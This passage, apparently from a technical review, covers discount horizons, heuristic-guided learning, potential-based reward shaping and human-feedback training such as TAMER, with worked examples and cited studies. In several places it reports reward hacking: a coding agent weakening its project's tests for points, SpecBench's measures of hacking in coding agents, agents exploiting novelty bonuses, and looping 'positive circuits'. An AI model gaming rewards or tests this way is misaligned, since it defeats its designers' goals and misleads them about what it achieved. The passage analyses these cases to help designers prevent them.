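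$$\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\varepsilon H$$

The agent may overrate its chosen policy by εH and underrate the truly best one by εH, so it loses at most 2εH through the wrong rewards. Adding this to the truncation term gives

$$R_{\max}(H_{\text{eval}}-H)+2\varepsilon H \;=\; R_{\max}H_{\text{eval}}-(R_{\max}-2\varepsilon)H$$

The overfitting term is unchanged, except that |Π_γ| now counts policies for the wrong rewards. Those rewards must be fixed in advance and lie in the same range. As a step in a longer argument, *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) proves a bound with the same 2ε/(1−γ) term.

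If ε is below R_max/2, the bound falls as H grows. With H_eval = 100 and every reward off by up to a tenth of R_max, the bound is 92 R_max at H = 10 and 20 R_max at H = 100. The longer horizon exposes the agent to more wrong rewards, but it gains more from the right ones. An ε of R_max/2 is a very large error, because a judge who gave every action the midpoint score without looking at it would never be further off than that. If ε is above R_max/2, the bound is lower for shorter horizons, but it exceeds the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing. This bound therefore gives no reason to shorten the horizon when errors are small and spread evenly over a task.

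The argument for short horizons depends on large reward errors that an agent can exploit only through multi-step plans. In the earlier example, the agent that weakened its project's tests received 5 points for an outcome worth 0, an error as large as the highest reward in the task. It could get those points only by planning three steps ahead, so a γ below 0.58 removed the incentive to weaken the tests.

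Suppose a large error begins 20 steps ahead and lasts forever. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides its weight by 67, while the weight of an error spread evenly over all steps falls only by a factor of 10. But genuine rewards that begin 20 steps ahead and last forever also lose weight by a factor of 67, because discounting depends only on when a reward arrives, not on whether it is right. A shorter horizon helps if the dangerous errors lie further away than most of the useful rewards. Farquhar and colleagues have this situation in mind when they treat the horizon as a setting that trades off safety against performance.

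We should expect uneven errors of this kind when a reward model is trained on human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that such a model can be accurate on average over the answers it was fitted to and still score answers in some regions far too highly. Optimisation then moves the policy towards those regions, so the average error a designer measures before training can be a poor guide to the ε that matters afterwards.

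Longer tasks may also create more opportunities for large errors. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, measures the severity of reward hacking in percentage points. For tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines of code, the worst result was 21 points. For those over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points. *SpecBench* attributes the increase mainly to the growing number of ways parts of a program interact. It varied task size, not the optimisation horizon, so it supports the claim that long tasks contain severe errors but doesn't show that short-sighted training would avoid them.

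### Replacing the lost future with a guess

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that lowering γ isn't feasible when a task is long and rewards are sparse, as when an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal. If the goal is 200 steps away, an agent that looks 10 steps ahead has almost nothing to learn from.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon and put an estimate in place of what they cut off. The estimate is a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best return obtainable from state s. It can come from an engineer's knowledge or from old data. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the agent relies on it. The agent trains on a reshaped reward and a lower discount factor:

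$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb E[h(s')],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma$$

where s′ is the next state. With λ = 1 this is the original problem. With λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and takes the heuristic's word for everything after that. In between, each further step replaces part of the guess with experience. The agent still acts in full-length episodes and only the learning calculation changes. Designers can raise λ during training, so that the guess matters less as experience accumulates. Potential-based reward shaping, the subject of the next section, adds a similar bonus but keeps the discount factor at γ.

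The shortfall of any policy π in the original task then splits exactly into two parts, regret and bias:

$$\text{Regret}=-\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\tilde A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

$$\text{Bias}=V^*(d_0)-\tilde V^*(d_0)+\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[h(s')-\tilde V^*(s')\big]$$

Here V* and Ṽ* are the best achievable values in the original and reshaped tasks, d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and Ã* is an action's advantage relative to the best action in the reshaped task, so it is never positive. Regret is what the agent loses by solving the reshaped task imperfectly. It adds up over all the states the agent visits, discounted at the original γ, so an agent that learns to act well only at the start will still have high regret. Bias is what the agent loses because the reshaped task differs from the original. Lower values of λ make regret easier to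 reduce because they shorten the task, but they can increase bias if the guess is poor.

With a perfect heuristic, bias is zero for every λ, and the agent can act well while looking only one step ahead. Adding a constant to the heuristic changes nothing, because only differences between states affect the agent's choices. If h is within ε of V* everywhere, after the best such shift, Cheng and colleagues show that

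$$\text{Bias}\le\frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, which reduces the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 9, this limit is 119ε. An intermediate line of the proof simplifies to a tighter limit, 2(1−λ)γε/(1−γ), or about 20ε for the same settings. Without a heuristic, lowering γ to reach the same horizon gives a truncation term of about 91, on a scale where values run up to 100. A heuristic within 4.5 points of the true value everywhere therefore gives a better guarantee than no heuristic.

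Optimistic mistakes do much more damage than pessimistic ones. If h overrates a state, the agent has a reason to go there and can collect the false bonus repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic "improvable" if, in every state, some action's immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state is at least as high as the guess for the current state. An improvable heuristic never exceeds the value the agent can achieve, so the part of the bias that comes from overrating disappears. If such a heuristic is at most ε too low along the best policy's path, the bias is below ε, compared with the general limit of 20ε.

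A small example shows why the choice of heuristic matters. Ten states form a chain with an exit at each end. The agent starts in state 3, and the best policy at γ = 0.9 is to always move right. With half that discount factor and no heuristic, the agent adopts a short-sighted policy. Using that policy's own value function as the heuristic doesn't correct the mistake at λ = 0.5. Using the value function of an agent that moves at random does correct it, because those values rise and fall along the chain in the same pattern as the best values. This works even though moving at random earns less from state 3 than the short-sighted policy.

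Random behaviour is a surprisingly good guide in other tasks too. With λ = 0 and a random policy's value function as h, the reshaped reward is the return from taking one action and then acting at random. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) found that choosing the action with the highest such return is optimal in many tasks in the BRIDGE collection. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), added randomness by making actions "sticky" and found that the same rule approximately solved more than half of the tasks. (Both papers use "effective horizon" to mean how much lookahead a task requires, not 1/(1−γ).) The lookahead is short, but the random runs used to estimate the return are long enough to include late rewards.

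Cheng and colleagues then tested the method on simulated robots, using Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, as the base. In one task, an arm had to reach a target and received a penalty of 1 at every step until it arrived. The heuristic was mainly the distance to the target. The base algorithm struggled to learn, with or without potential-based shaping, while the heuristic-guided version reached the best performance much faster.

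For four walking and swimming robots, the heuristic was a neural network trained to predict returns from about 500,000 recorded steps, collected with 50 policies of varying quality. It also sped up learning, though only slightly for one robot, and it may have led another to a worse final policy. Lowering the discount factor without the heuristic did no better than the base algorithm with the same head start from imitation. On the one-legged Hopper, the best setting held λ near 0.95, which cut the effective horizon from 1,000 steps to about 20, and performance dropped when λ went above 0.98. The gain on Hopper therefore came from combining a shorter horizon with the heuristic's estimate of returns beyond it.

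The comparison does not count the training needed to produce the heuristic. The 50 policies came from earlier training runs of the same algorithm, so the experiments only show what a designer gains from a heuristic that is already available. The advantage of pessimism was also hard to obtain in practice. A variant that assigned low values to unfamiliar states helped slightly on one robot and hurt on two, but this variant did not meet the conditions of the theory.

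### When looking ahead gains little

Other tasks need no heuristic because the agent's present choice hardly affects the distant future. Even the designers' preferred horizon may be longer than necessary. Any task with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell discount factor, above which raising γ no longer changes which policies are best. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines this threshold formally and derives upper bounds on it. In the patch-or-fix example it is about 0.69, so an agent with an accurate model loses nothing by planning at γ = 0.7, although the truncation term for γ_eval = 0.99 would allow a loss of almost 97 times the maximum reward.

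Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), looked for features of a task that limit the loss when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of their bounds, which uses two such features. Value variation, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states under the best policy for γ. Action variation, δ_M, measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, from 0 for no influence to 2 for entirely different destinations. The loss from planning at γ is at most

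$$\frac{\kappa\,(\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma)}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\cdot\frac{\delta_M/2}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}(1-\delta_M/2)}$$

In the worst case, κ is R_max/(1−γ) and δ_M is 2, and the formula becomes the truncation term. If the best and worst states differ in value by only R_max (κ = R_max), the limit for γ = 0.9 and γ_eval = 0.99 drops from 90 R_max to 9 R_max. Reducing the action variation δ_M from 2 to 0.2 lowers the limit by only 8 per cent, and δ_M has to fall to about 0.02 before the limit halves, because even a slight influence on where the agent ends up adds up over a long evaluation horizon.

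Lefebvre and Durand argue that designers can reasonably train a recommender system on immediate responses alone if today's recommendation doesn't affect how tomorrow's turns out. This condition is hard to meet, because any recommendation that changes what a person likes, or whether they come back, violates it.

Lefebvre and Durand also studied agents that can't see the full state. They generated 10,000 random ten-state tasks and merged states so that the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one of them. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the agent saw less, and γ = 0 was enough when all states looked the same. In a second experiment, agents learned to balance a pole on a cart. The longest horizon worked best with perfect sensors, a shorter one could do better with a little noise, and no horizon worked with heavy noise.

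The results on random tasks compare each agent with the best policy for what it can observe, so they don't show that the agent does well by the designers' standard. An agent that observes very little loses little from a shorter horizon because it couldn't have made use of a longer one, and better sensors might help it far more than any change in γ.

### Horizons for learned rewards

Designers often have no reward function and infer one from an expert's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues studied the horizon in this setting. Their bound has the same truncation term as before. Its other part starts from the 2εH derived above, but ε now depends on H. Demonstrations cover only some states, and the limit on the error in the inferred reward grows slightly faster than in proportion to H, because a longer horizon makes more policies possible. Multiplying that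 limit by 2H gives growth of at least H², so scarce demonstrations can favour a shorter horizon where a fixed, evenly spread error of the same size would not.

They tested this on two kinds of grid world, each with a simpler and a harder version. The expert's discount factor (γ) was 0.99, and they ran two standard inference algorithms with a range of lower values. They then counted the states where the learned policy's action differed from the expert's. The best γ was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for every amount of data.

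The best γ depended on the amount of data in a less simple way than in the planning experiments. It was high with very few demonstrations, fell sharply as more were added, and then gradually rose again. Xu and colleagues' explanation for the high starting value is that a long horizon lets the algorithm infer what to do in states the expert never visited, which outweighs the overfitting when data is so scarce. Choosing γ by cross-validation, with a fifth of the demonstrations held out, worked nearly as well as choosing it with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and better than using the expert's true discount factor.

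However, counting mismatched actions treats all mistakes as equal. A policy that copies the expert in 99 of 100 states could still lose most of the return if the remaining state is the one where the expert chooses the fix over the patch.

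## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers who want to keep a long horizon can still help an agent by adding small rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this with a simulated bicycle that had to reach a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalize it for moving further away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading back.

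Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designers add 3 points for each move to the right, a step right followed by a step left earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 points for each move to the left fixes this. The two steps then lose 2 points in total, as they did before the designers added anything, and the agent heads for the goal.

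### Why the extra rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general method. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent trains on the original reward plus F. Whatever Φ the designer chooses, this sum has the same optimal policies as the original reward.

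To see why, add up the shaping rewards over an episode of T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount, once added when the agent arrives in the state and once subtracted when it leaves. These pairs cancel. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) also disappears if the episode goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, or if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions can't change it. For any policy, therefore,

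$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s),\qquad V'(s)=V(s)-\Phi(s),\qquad A'(s,a)=A(s,a)$$

where the primes mark the shaped task. As Klassen notes, this means that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. The difference in expected return between any two policies is the same with and without shaping.

Because of this cancellation, if policy-gradient training weights each action by the full return that follows it, shaping subtracts Φ(s_t) from that weight, as a baseline does. A good potential can then make the gradient estimate less noisy, but it cannot change the average direction of the update.

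### Conditions for the guarantee

The shaping formula and the learning algorithm have to use the same γ. If they don't, the two copies of each potential carry different weights and no longer cancel.

The potentials also have to be bounded if episodes can last forever. Otherwise a potential could grow by a factor of 1/γ at every step, and γᵀΦ(s_T) would never shrink.

If episodes end, the potential of every final state must be zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) examines this condition. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain the reason for it in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping adds a state's potential to the reward when the agent arrives and subtracts it on the next step. If there is no next step, the agent keeps the added amount.

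This rule shows why adding the same bonus c to every reward can be a mistake, even though it favours no particular state. Müller and Kudenko point out that the bonus amounts to a constant potential of c/(γ−1), which is −10 for a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9. Setting the final state's potential to zero would raise the shaping reward on the last step from 1 to 10, which is what the bonuses would be worth if the episode never ended. If the last step earns only the usual bonus of 1, the agent has a reason to put off finishing.

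Müller and Kudenko also set the last state's potential to zero when a time limit cuts an episode off. This is right if the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as a real ending. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends that the algorithm instead add the estimated value of the last state when an episode stops for an outside reason like this. Shaping lowers that estimate by Φ(s_T), so the shaping reward must keep the last potential for the two to cancel.

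### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a shaping reward without the potential form makes a worse policy optimal in at least one environment, though not necessarily in every one. They state that other changes to the reward may fail "unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

In the patch-or-fix example with γ = 0.9, the patch has a return of 1 and the fix 2.19. A bonus of 1 point for patching narrows the gap between the two actions, so it doesn't have the potential form. The bonus is harmless here because the fix still has the higher return, 2.19 to 2. But if the fix earned 2 points instead of 3, its return would be 1.46, and the same bonus would make patching optimal. Designers therefore need to know something about the project before they can safely offer the bonus, but they can use a potential without that knowledge.

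Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes are safe in one known environment. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if there is a function Ψ for which

$$\mathbb E\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that were optimal before. Ψ serves as the new value function. Bad actions can earn almost anything, as long as they stay below the good ones. This gives designers far more freedom than potentials do, but to use it they must already know which actions are optimal, and that is usually what they are training the agent to find out.

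Designers have less freedom to change the reward if they care about more than the optimal policy. Some agents choose actions at random, with better actions more probable. Skalse and colleagues show that only two kinds of change preserve such an agent's whole policy: potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. They also suggest that it may be wise to preserve the ordering of all policies, since practical algorithms often miss the optimum. Potential-based shaping preserves this ordering, so some measures of the distance between two reward functions ignore such shaping.

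### Why learning may not get faster

The best potential would be the optimal value function, V*. With Φ = V*, an optimal action earns an average shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less, so the agent could judge each action by its immediate reward. Designers don't have V*, but they can approximate it from distances, subgoals or, more recently, a vision-language model's estimate of progress.

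Ng and colleagues did this on a grid where the agent lost 1 point per move and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a grid where the agent had to collect flags in order, they multiplied the estimated length of the whole trip by the share that remained. They found that such potentials could greatly reduce learning time.

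A potential Φ has the same effect as an initial guess about the value of each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both agents make the same updates, so their estimates always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, the agents behave identically under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions, which depend only on how the estimates compare with one another.

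Initial estimates can also slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if they are too low, an agent may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the task to find the goal. In environments without randomness, optimistic estimates reduce this to a polynomial number.

Müller and Kudenko show that even a perfect potential can fail in practice. On a 25-by-25 grid where only the goal gave a reward, they set Φ = V* and varied the agent's initial estimates. With all estimates at 0, the agent learned quickly but took much longer to become stable. Starting them at 0.01 removed this problem. With estimates at 1 or −1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. If untried actions start at 1, the agent keeps trying every alternative, because even the best action earns a shaped reward of only 0. If they start at −1, a mediocre action tried early can look better than the best action if the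 agent hasn't tried the best one yet.

Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every non-final state, chosen to offset the initial estimates and the usual reward. The potential still ranks these states in the same order. But the potential of final states has to stay at zero, so early in training the constant can push the agent towards or away from ending the episode. That makes the method less useful when episodes are short or when it matters which final state the agent reaches.

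Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative when an agent makes real progress. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from a state with potential 100 to one with potential 101 receives a shaping reward of −0.01. The next potential has to exceed about 101.01 for the reward to be positive. This does not change the optimal policy, but it can make an inexperienced agent avoid steps in the right direction. Weak or misleading early guidance may partly explain why Cheng and colleagues' simulated arm struggled both with and without potential-based shaping.

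### Changing potentials and free-form advice

Designers may want to revise the potential Φ as they learn more about a task. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if Φ changes over time, provided that the number added when the agent arrives in a state is the same one subtracted when it leaves. The shaping rewards then still add up to minus the potential that the starting state had when the agent began. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because no fixed set of initial estimates can reproduce a changing potential.

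It is harder to use advice that doesn't come as a potential at all, such as "moving right is good". In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice. Their method learns a potential for each pair of state and action by treating the advice, with its sign reversed, as a reward and estimating its long-run value. Once that estimate is accurate, it satisfies

$$\Phi(s,a)=-R_{\text{advice}}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\Phi(s',a')\big]$$

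Rearranging the equation shows that the shaping reward, γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), equals the advice on average. The method therefore seemed able to add any advice to the reward without changing the optimal policy, as long as Φ started at zero.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. When potentials depend on actions, the sum leaves a term, −Φ(s,a), that can differ between actions in the same state. This term was taken to be zero, the potential's initial value, in the original argument, but that is correct only for the first step. At later steps, the current potential distorts the comparison between actions. This makes sense because an agent that receives the task's reward plus the advice at every step has an incentive to maximise their sum.

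Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest path, even with more exploration. When they corrected for the current potential each time the agent chose an action, it did find the path, but good advice then slowed learning. Positive advice makes the potentials more and more negative, so the correction at the moment of choice was larger than the encouragement from earlier shaping rewards, and this discouraged the agent from taking the advised actions.

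Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns the value of the task and the value of the advice separately, and uses both to choose actions. The weight on the advice falls steadily to zero, after which only the task's own reward counts. With PIES, the agent found the shortest path despite bad advice, and good advice helped it learn faster on a larger grid and a pole-balancing task. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned the fading to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, bad advice faded over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Designers who don't know how good their advice is cannot set the fading speed this way in advance.

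### Bonuses for exploring

More recent work applies the same idea to bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states, which help an agent that might otherwise never find a reward. An agent can hack these bonuses, for example by staying near a source of endless random novelty. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several earlier safeguards on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. Some take each bonus back after a delay or at the end of the episode, while another, PIES, fades the bonuses out. None did better than the unprotected bonus.

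Their own method, ADOPS, keeps separate estimates of the value of the task's rewards and of the bonuses. It changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions are best, and then by just enough to prevent that. The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does. Potentials don't allow this, but the wider set described by Skalse and colleagues does. ADOPS outperformed the plain bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. The ideal form of ADOPS uses the exact values of optimal behaviour. A real agent has to use estimates from its neural networks, so the protection is weakest early in training, when the estimates are poor.

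Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods whose rewards change during training and asks when their guarantees still hold in modern systems. One difficulty arises because many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them. If the stored steps keep shaping rewards computed from an older potential, the amount added on entering a state may no longer match the amount subtracted on leaving it. Recomputing the shaping reward each time the algorithm reuses a step avoids this. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how fast a shaping signal can change without making learning unstable.

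Neural networks also weaken the guarantee. Knox notes that users of potential-based shaping often overlook its assumption that the agent stores a separate value for every state. A network approximates these values instead, and it may represent Q more accurately than Q − Φ, or the reverse. The learned policies can therefore differ with and without shaping, even though the optimal policy is the same.

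### When training looks less far ahead

The guarantee also fails if the learning algorithm's horizon is shorter than the one used for shaping. In the patch-or-fix example, with γ = 0.9 in the shaping formula, the true value of the starting state is 3 × 0.9³ = 2.19. A half-finished fix, one step later, is worth 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, and patched code is worth 0 because no further reward follows.

Suppose the potential equals these true values and the agent learns only from immediate scores. The fix then scores 0.9 × 2.43 − 2.19 = 0, and the patch scores 1 − 2.19 = −1.19. Shaping switches the agent's choice from the patch to the fix because the potential includes all the later rewards that the agent would otherwise ignore.

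Suppose the designers value the half-finished fix at only 0.5 and get everything else right. The first step of the fix then scores 0.45 − 2.19 = −1.74, which is worse than the patch. An agent with the full horizon recovers this loss on the next step, when the potential rises from 0.5 to its correct value of 2.7. An agent that sees only one step ahead doesn't count that later gain.

| Potential of the half-finished fix | What the agent counts | Fix | Patch | Choice |
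|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.43 (correct) | one step | 0 | −1.19 | fix |
| 2.43 (correct) | all steps, γ = 0.9 | 0 | −1.19 | fix |
| 0.5 (too low) | one step | −1.74 | −1.19 | patch |
| 0.5 (too low) | all steps, γ = 0.9 | 0 | −1.19 | fix |

For horizons in between, let the shaping formula use γ and the learning algorithm a smaller discount factor, γ_learn. With zero potential at the end of the episode, the shaping rewards add up to

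$$-\Phi(s_0)+(\gamma-\gamma_{\text{learn}})\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma_{\text{learn}}^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The second term is zero when the two discount factors are equal. Otherwise, the agent in effect earns a bonus for every state it enters, proportional to that state's potential. This is the bonus Cheng and colleagues use in heuristic-guided learning, with Φ as the heuristic and λ = γ_learn/γ. Shortening the horizon of a shaped task therefore turns it into heuristic-guided learning, where a poor heuristic can change which policy is best.

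A flawed potential can still help. Without shaping, the agent chooses the fix only when γ_learn is above 0.69. Valuing the half-finished fix at 0.5 lowers that threshold to about 0.29, because the later potentials are correct.

A plausible potential can also make matters worse. Suppose the designers give 2 points of potential to any state where the error message is gone, and 0 to all others, including the end of the episode. The patch removes the message immediately, while the fix removes it only on completion. At γ_learn = 0.75, an agent without shaping values the fix at 1.27 and the patch at 1, so it chooses the fix. With this potential, the patch's value rises to 1.69 and the agent chooses the patch. The agent now needs a γ_learn of about 0.80 to choose the fix.

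Using γ_learn in the shaping formula would restore the guarantee, but only for the shortened task. If γ_learn is 0.5, the patch is optimal in that task, and no potential that meets the conditions can change this. Designers must then choose between shaping that preserves the shortened task's wrong policy and shaping that can correct it only if the potential is good enough.

Safeguards that take bonuses back at the end of an episode have the same weakness. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, cancelling a 1-point bonus 100 steps later takes a deduction of about 2.7 points. An agent that learns with γ = 0.9 values that deduction at less than 0.0001 points when it receives the bonus, so the deduction cancels almost none of it.

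The task and the algorithm often have different discount factors. Knox recommends no discounting for tasks with a natural end, but says algorithms in deep reinforcement learning usually use 0.99 or less. In a driving task with ten steps per second, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward to a tenth of its value after about 23 seconds, and 0.9 does so after about 2 seconds.

### How designers shape rewards in practice

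*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to teach cars to drive. At least 13 of them shaped their rewards, by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles or steering straight, or by penalising lane changes. Each of these incentives often favours good driving but can also conflict with it. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

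Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely, in most cases by writing to their authors. Eight of the ten shaped their rewards, but none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether shaping changed the optimal policy. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping rewards. One of these reported that, as a side effect, its car always tried to return to the middle of the track even when another line was better.

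The review also compared a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for this test, and seven of their reward functions scored the crash higher. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The other two functions scored staying parked higher than the crash, but they would still score driving above staying parked at crash rates far higher than society accepts. Even the stricter one would do so for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the review's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers.

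Shaping was not the only cause, since a penalty for crashing can also be too small. But one of the seven reward functions, published with the driving simulator CARLA, breaks the rule that final states must have zero potential. It rewards each reduction in the distance to the destination, which is a change in potential without discounting. That reward is not taken back when the drive ends, so a car that crashes halfway keeps half of it. If the potential were zero at the end of every drive, the progress rewards would add up to the same total for the crashed car as for the parked one, and the designers would have had to reward arrival itself.

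The papers in this review are from 2020 or earlier, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found that driving rewards were often poorly formulated, ignored the driving context and lacked common standards.

Knox recommends writing the true reward first, keeping any shaping in a separate function and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the agent is learning to exploit the shaping. Few designers seem to work this way. All eight groups who described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. In a later survey of 24 reinforcement-learning experts, 92 per cent had done the same.

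In a related experiment, experts wrote rewards for a small task in which an agent has to find food and water. When writing them, 83 per cent of the experts scored each state by how desirable it looked and gave little thought to how the scores would add up over time. The optimal policies for the rewards that 53 per cent of the experts submitted did badly when the food and water were far apart.

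## Human trainers who reward behaviour as they watch

People who score an agent as it acts also tend to judge each moment on its own, and they have only a second or so to decide. Whether this does harm depends largely on how far ahead the agent looks.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. From these presses, a model Ĥ learns to predict the score for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

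$$a=\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

This is myopic training (γ = 0). The judgement horizon is also short, because the trainer has seen almost none of the action's consequences. TAMER relies on foresight feedback, meaning that a good trainer considers an action's long-term effects before pressing a key. The algorithm therefore has hardly any credit to assign and only has to predict the trainer's feedback from examples.

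The method has to allow for the trainer's reaction time. In one of the test tasks, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to score single actions. Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer who presses a button is responding to something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. Each action then gets a share of the feedback equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it, which is 37.5 per cent for an action that falls entirely within the range. If the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

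Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game their agents cleared about 66 lines per game. An agent that learned from the game's own score needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines per game. But the best score-trained program in the comparison cleared more than 580,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The programs also used different learning algorithms, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. The result still fits the general pattern for feedback given soon after the behaviour, which here led to fast progress but a much lower final score.

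### Positive circuits

An agent could also treat the trainer's scores as ordinary rewards and plan ahead to collect as many as possible. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that researchers had mostly avoided this. The discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards, whereas earlier projects with human rewards mostly used 0.7 to 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13 per cent of its weight.

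Their explanation starts from the fact that trainers tend to reward more than they punish. In data from earlier Tetris and driving experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game rewarded more than they punished.

With so much positive reward available, some loop of behaviour is likely to earn more than it costs. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, which rode around its starting point, had found one in a programmed reward. If a loop earns an average of 0.5 points per step, then at γ = 0.99 it is worth about

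$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.99}=50$$

Reaching the goal ends the episode, so no further reward follows. If the loop passes right next to the goal, entering the goal is the better choice only if it earns about 50 points at once, but one key press is worth 1 point.

A simple case shows how the problem grows with the horizon. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor, and the trainer gives 1 point for every step towards the goal and deducts p points for every step back. When the agent is one step from the goal, it can enter and get 1 point, or it can step back, step forward again and then enter, for a discounted return of −p + γ + γ². The detour gives the higher return whenever p is less than γ² + γ − 1.

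| Discount factor γ | Deduction needed for each step back |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.61 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 |

A trainer can praise a short-sighted agent's progress and ignore its mistakes, but has to take back almost all the reward that a far-sighted agent could earn by repeating the same step.

### What happened at different discount factors

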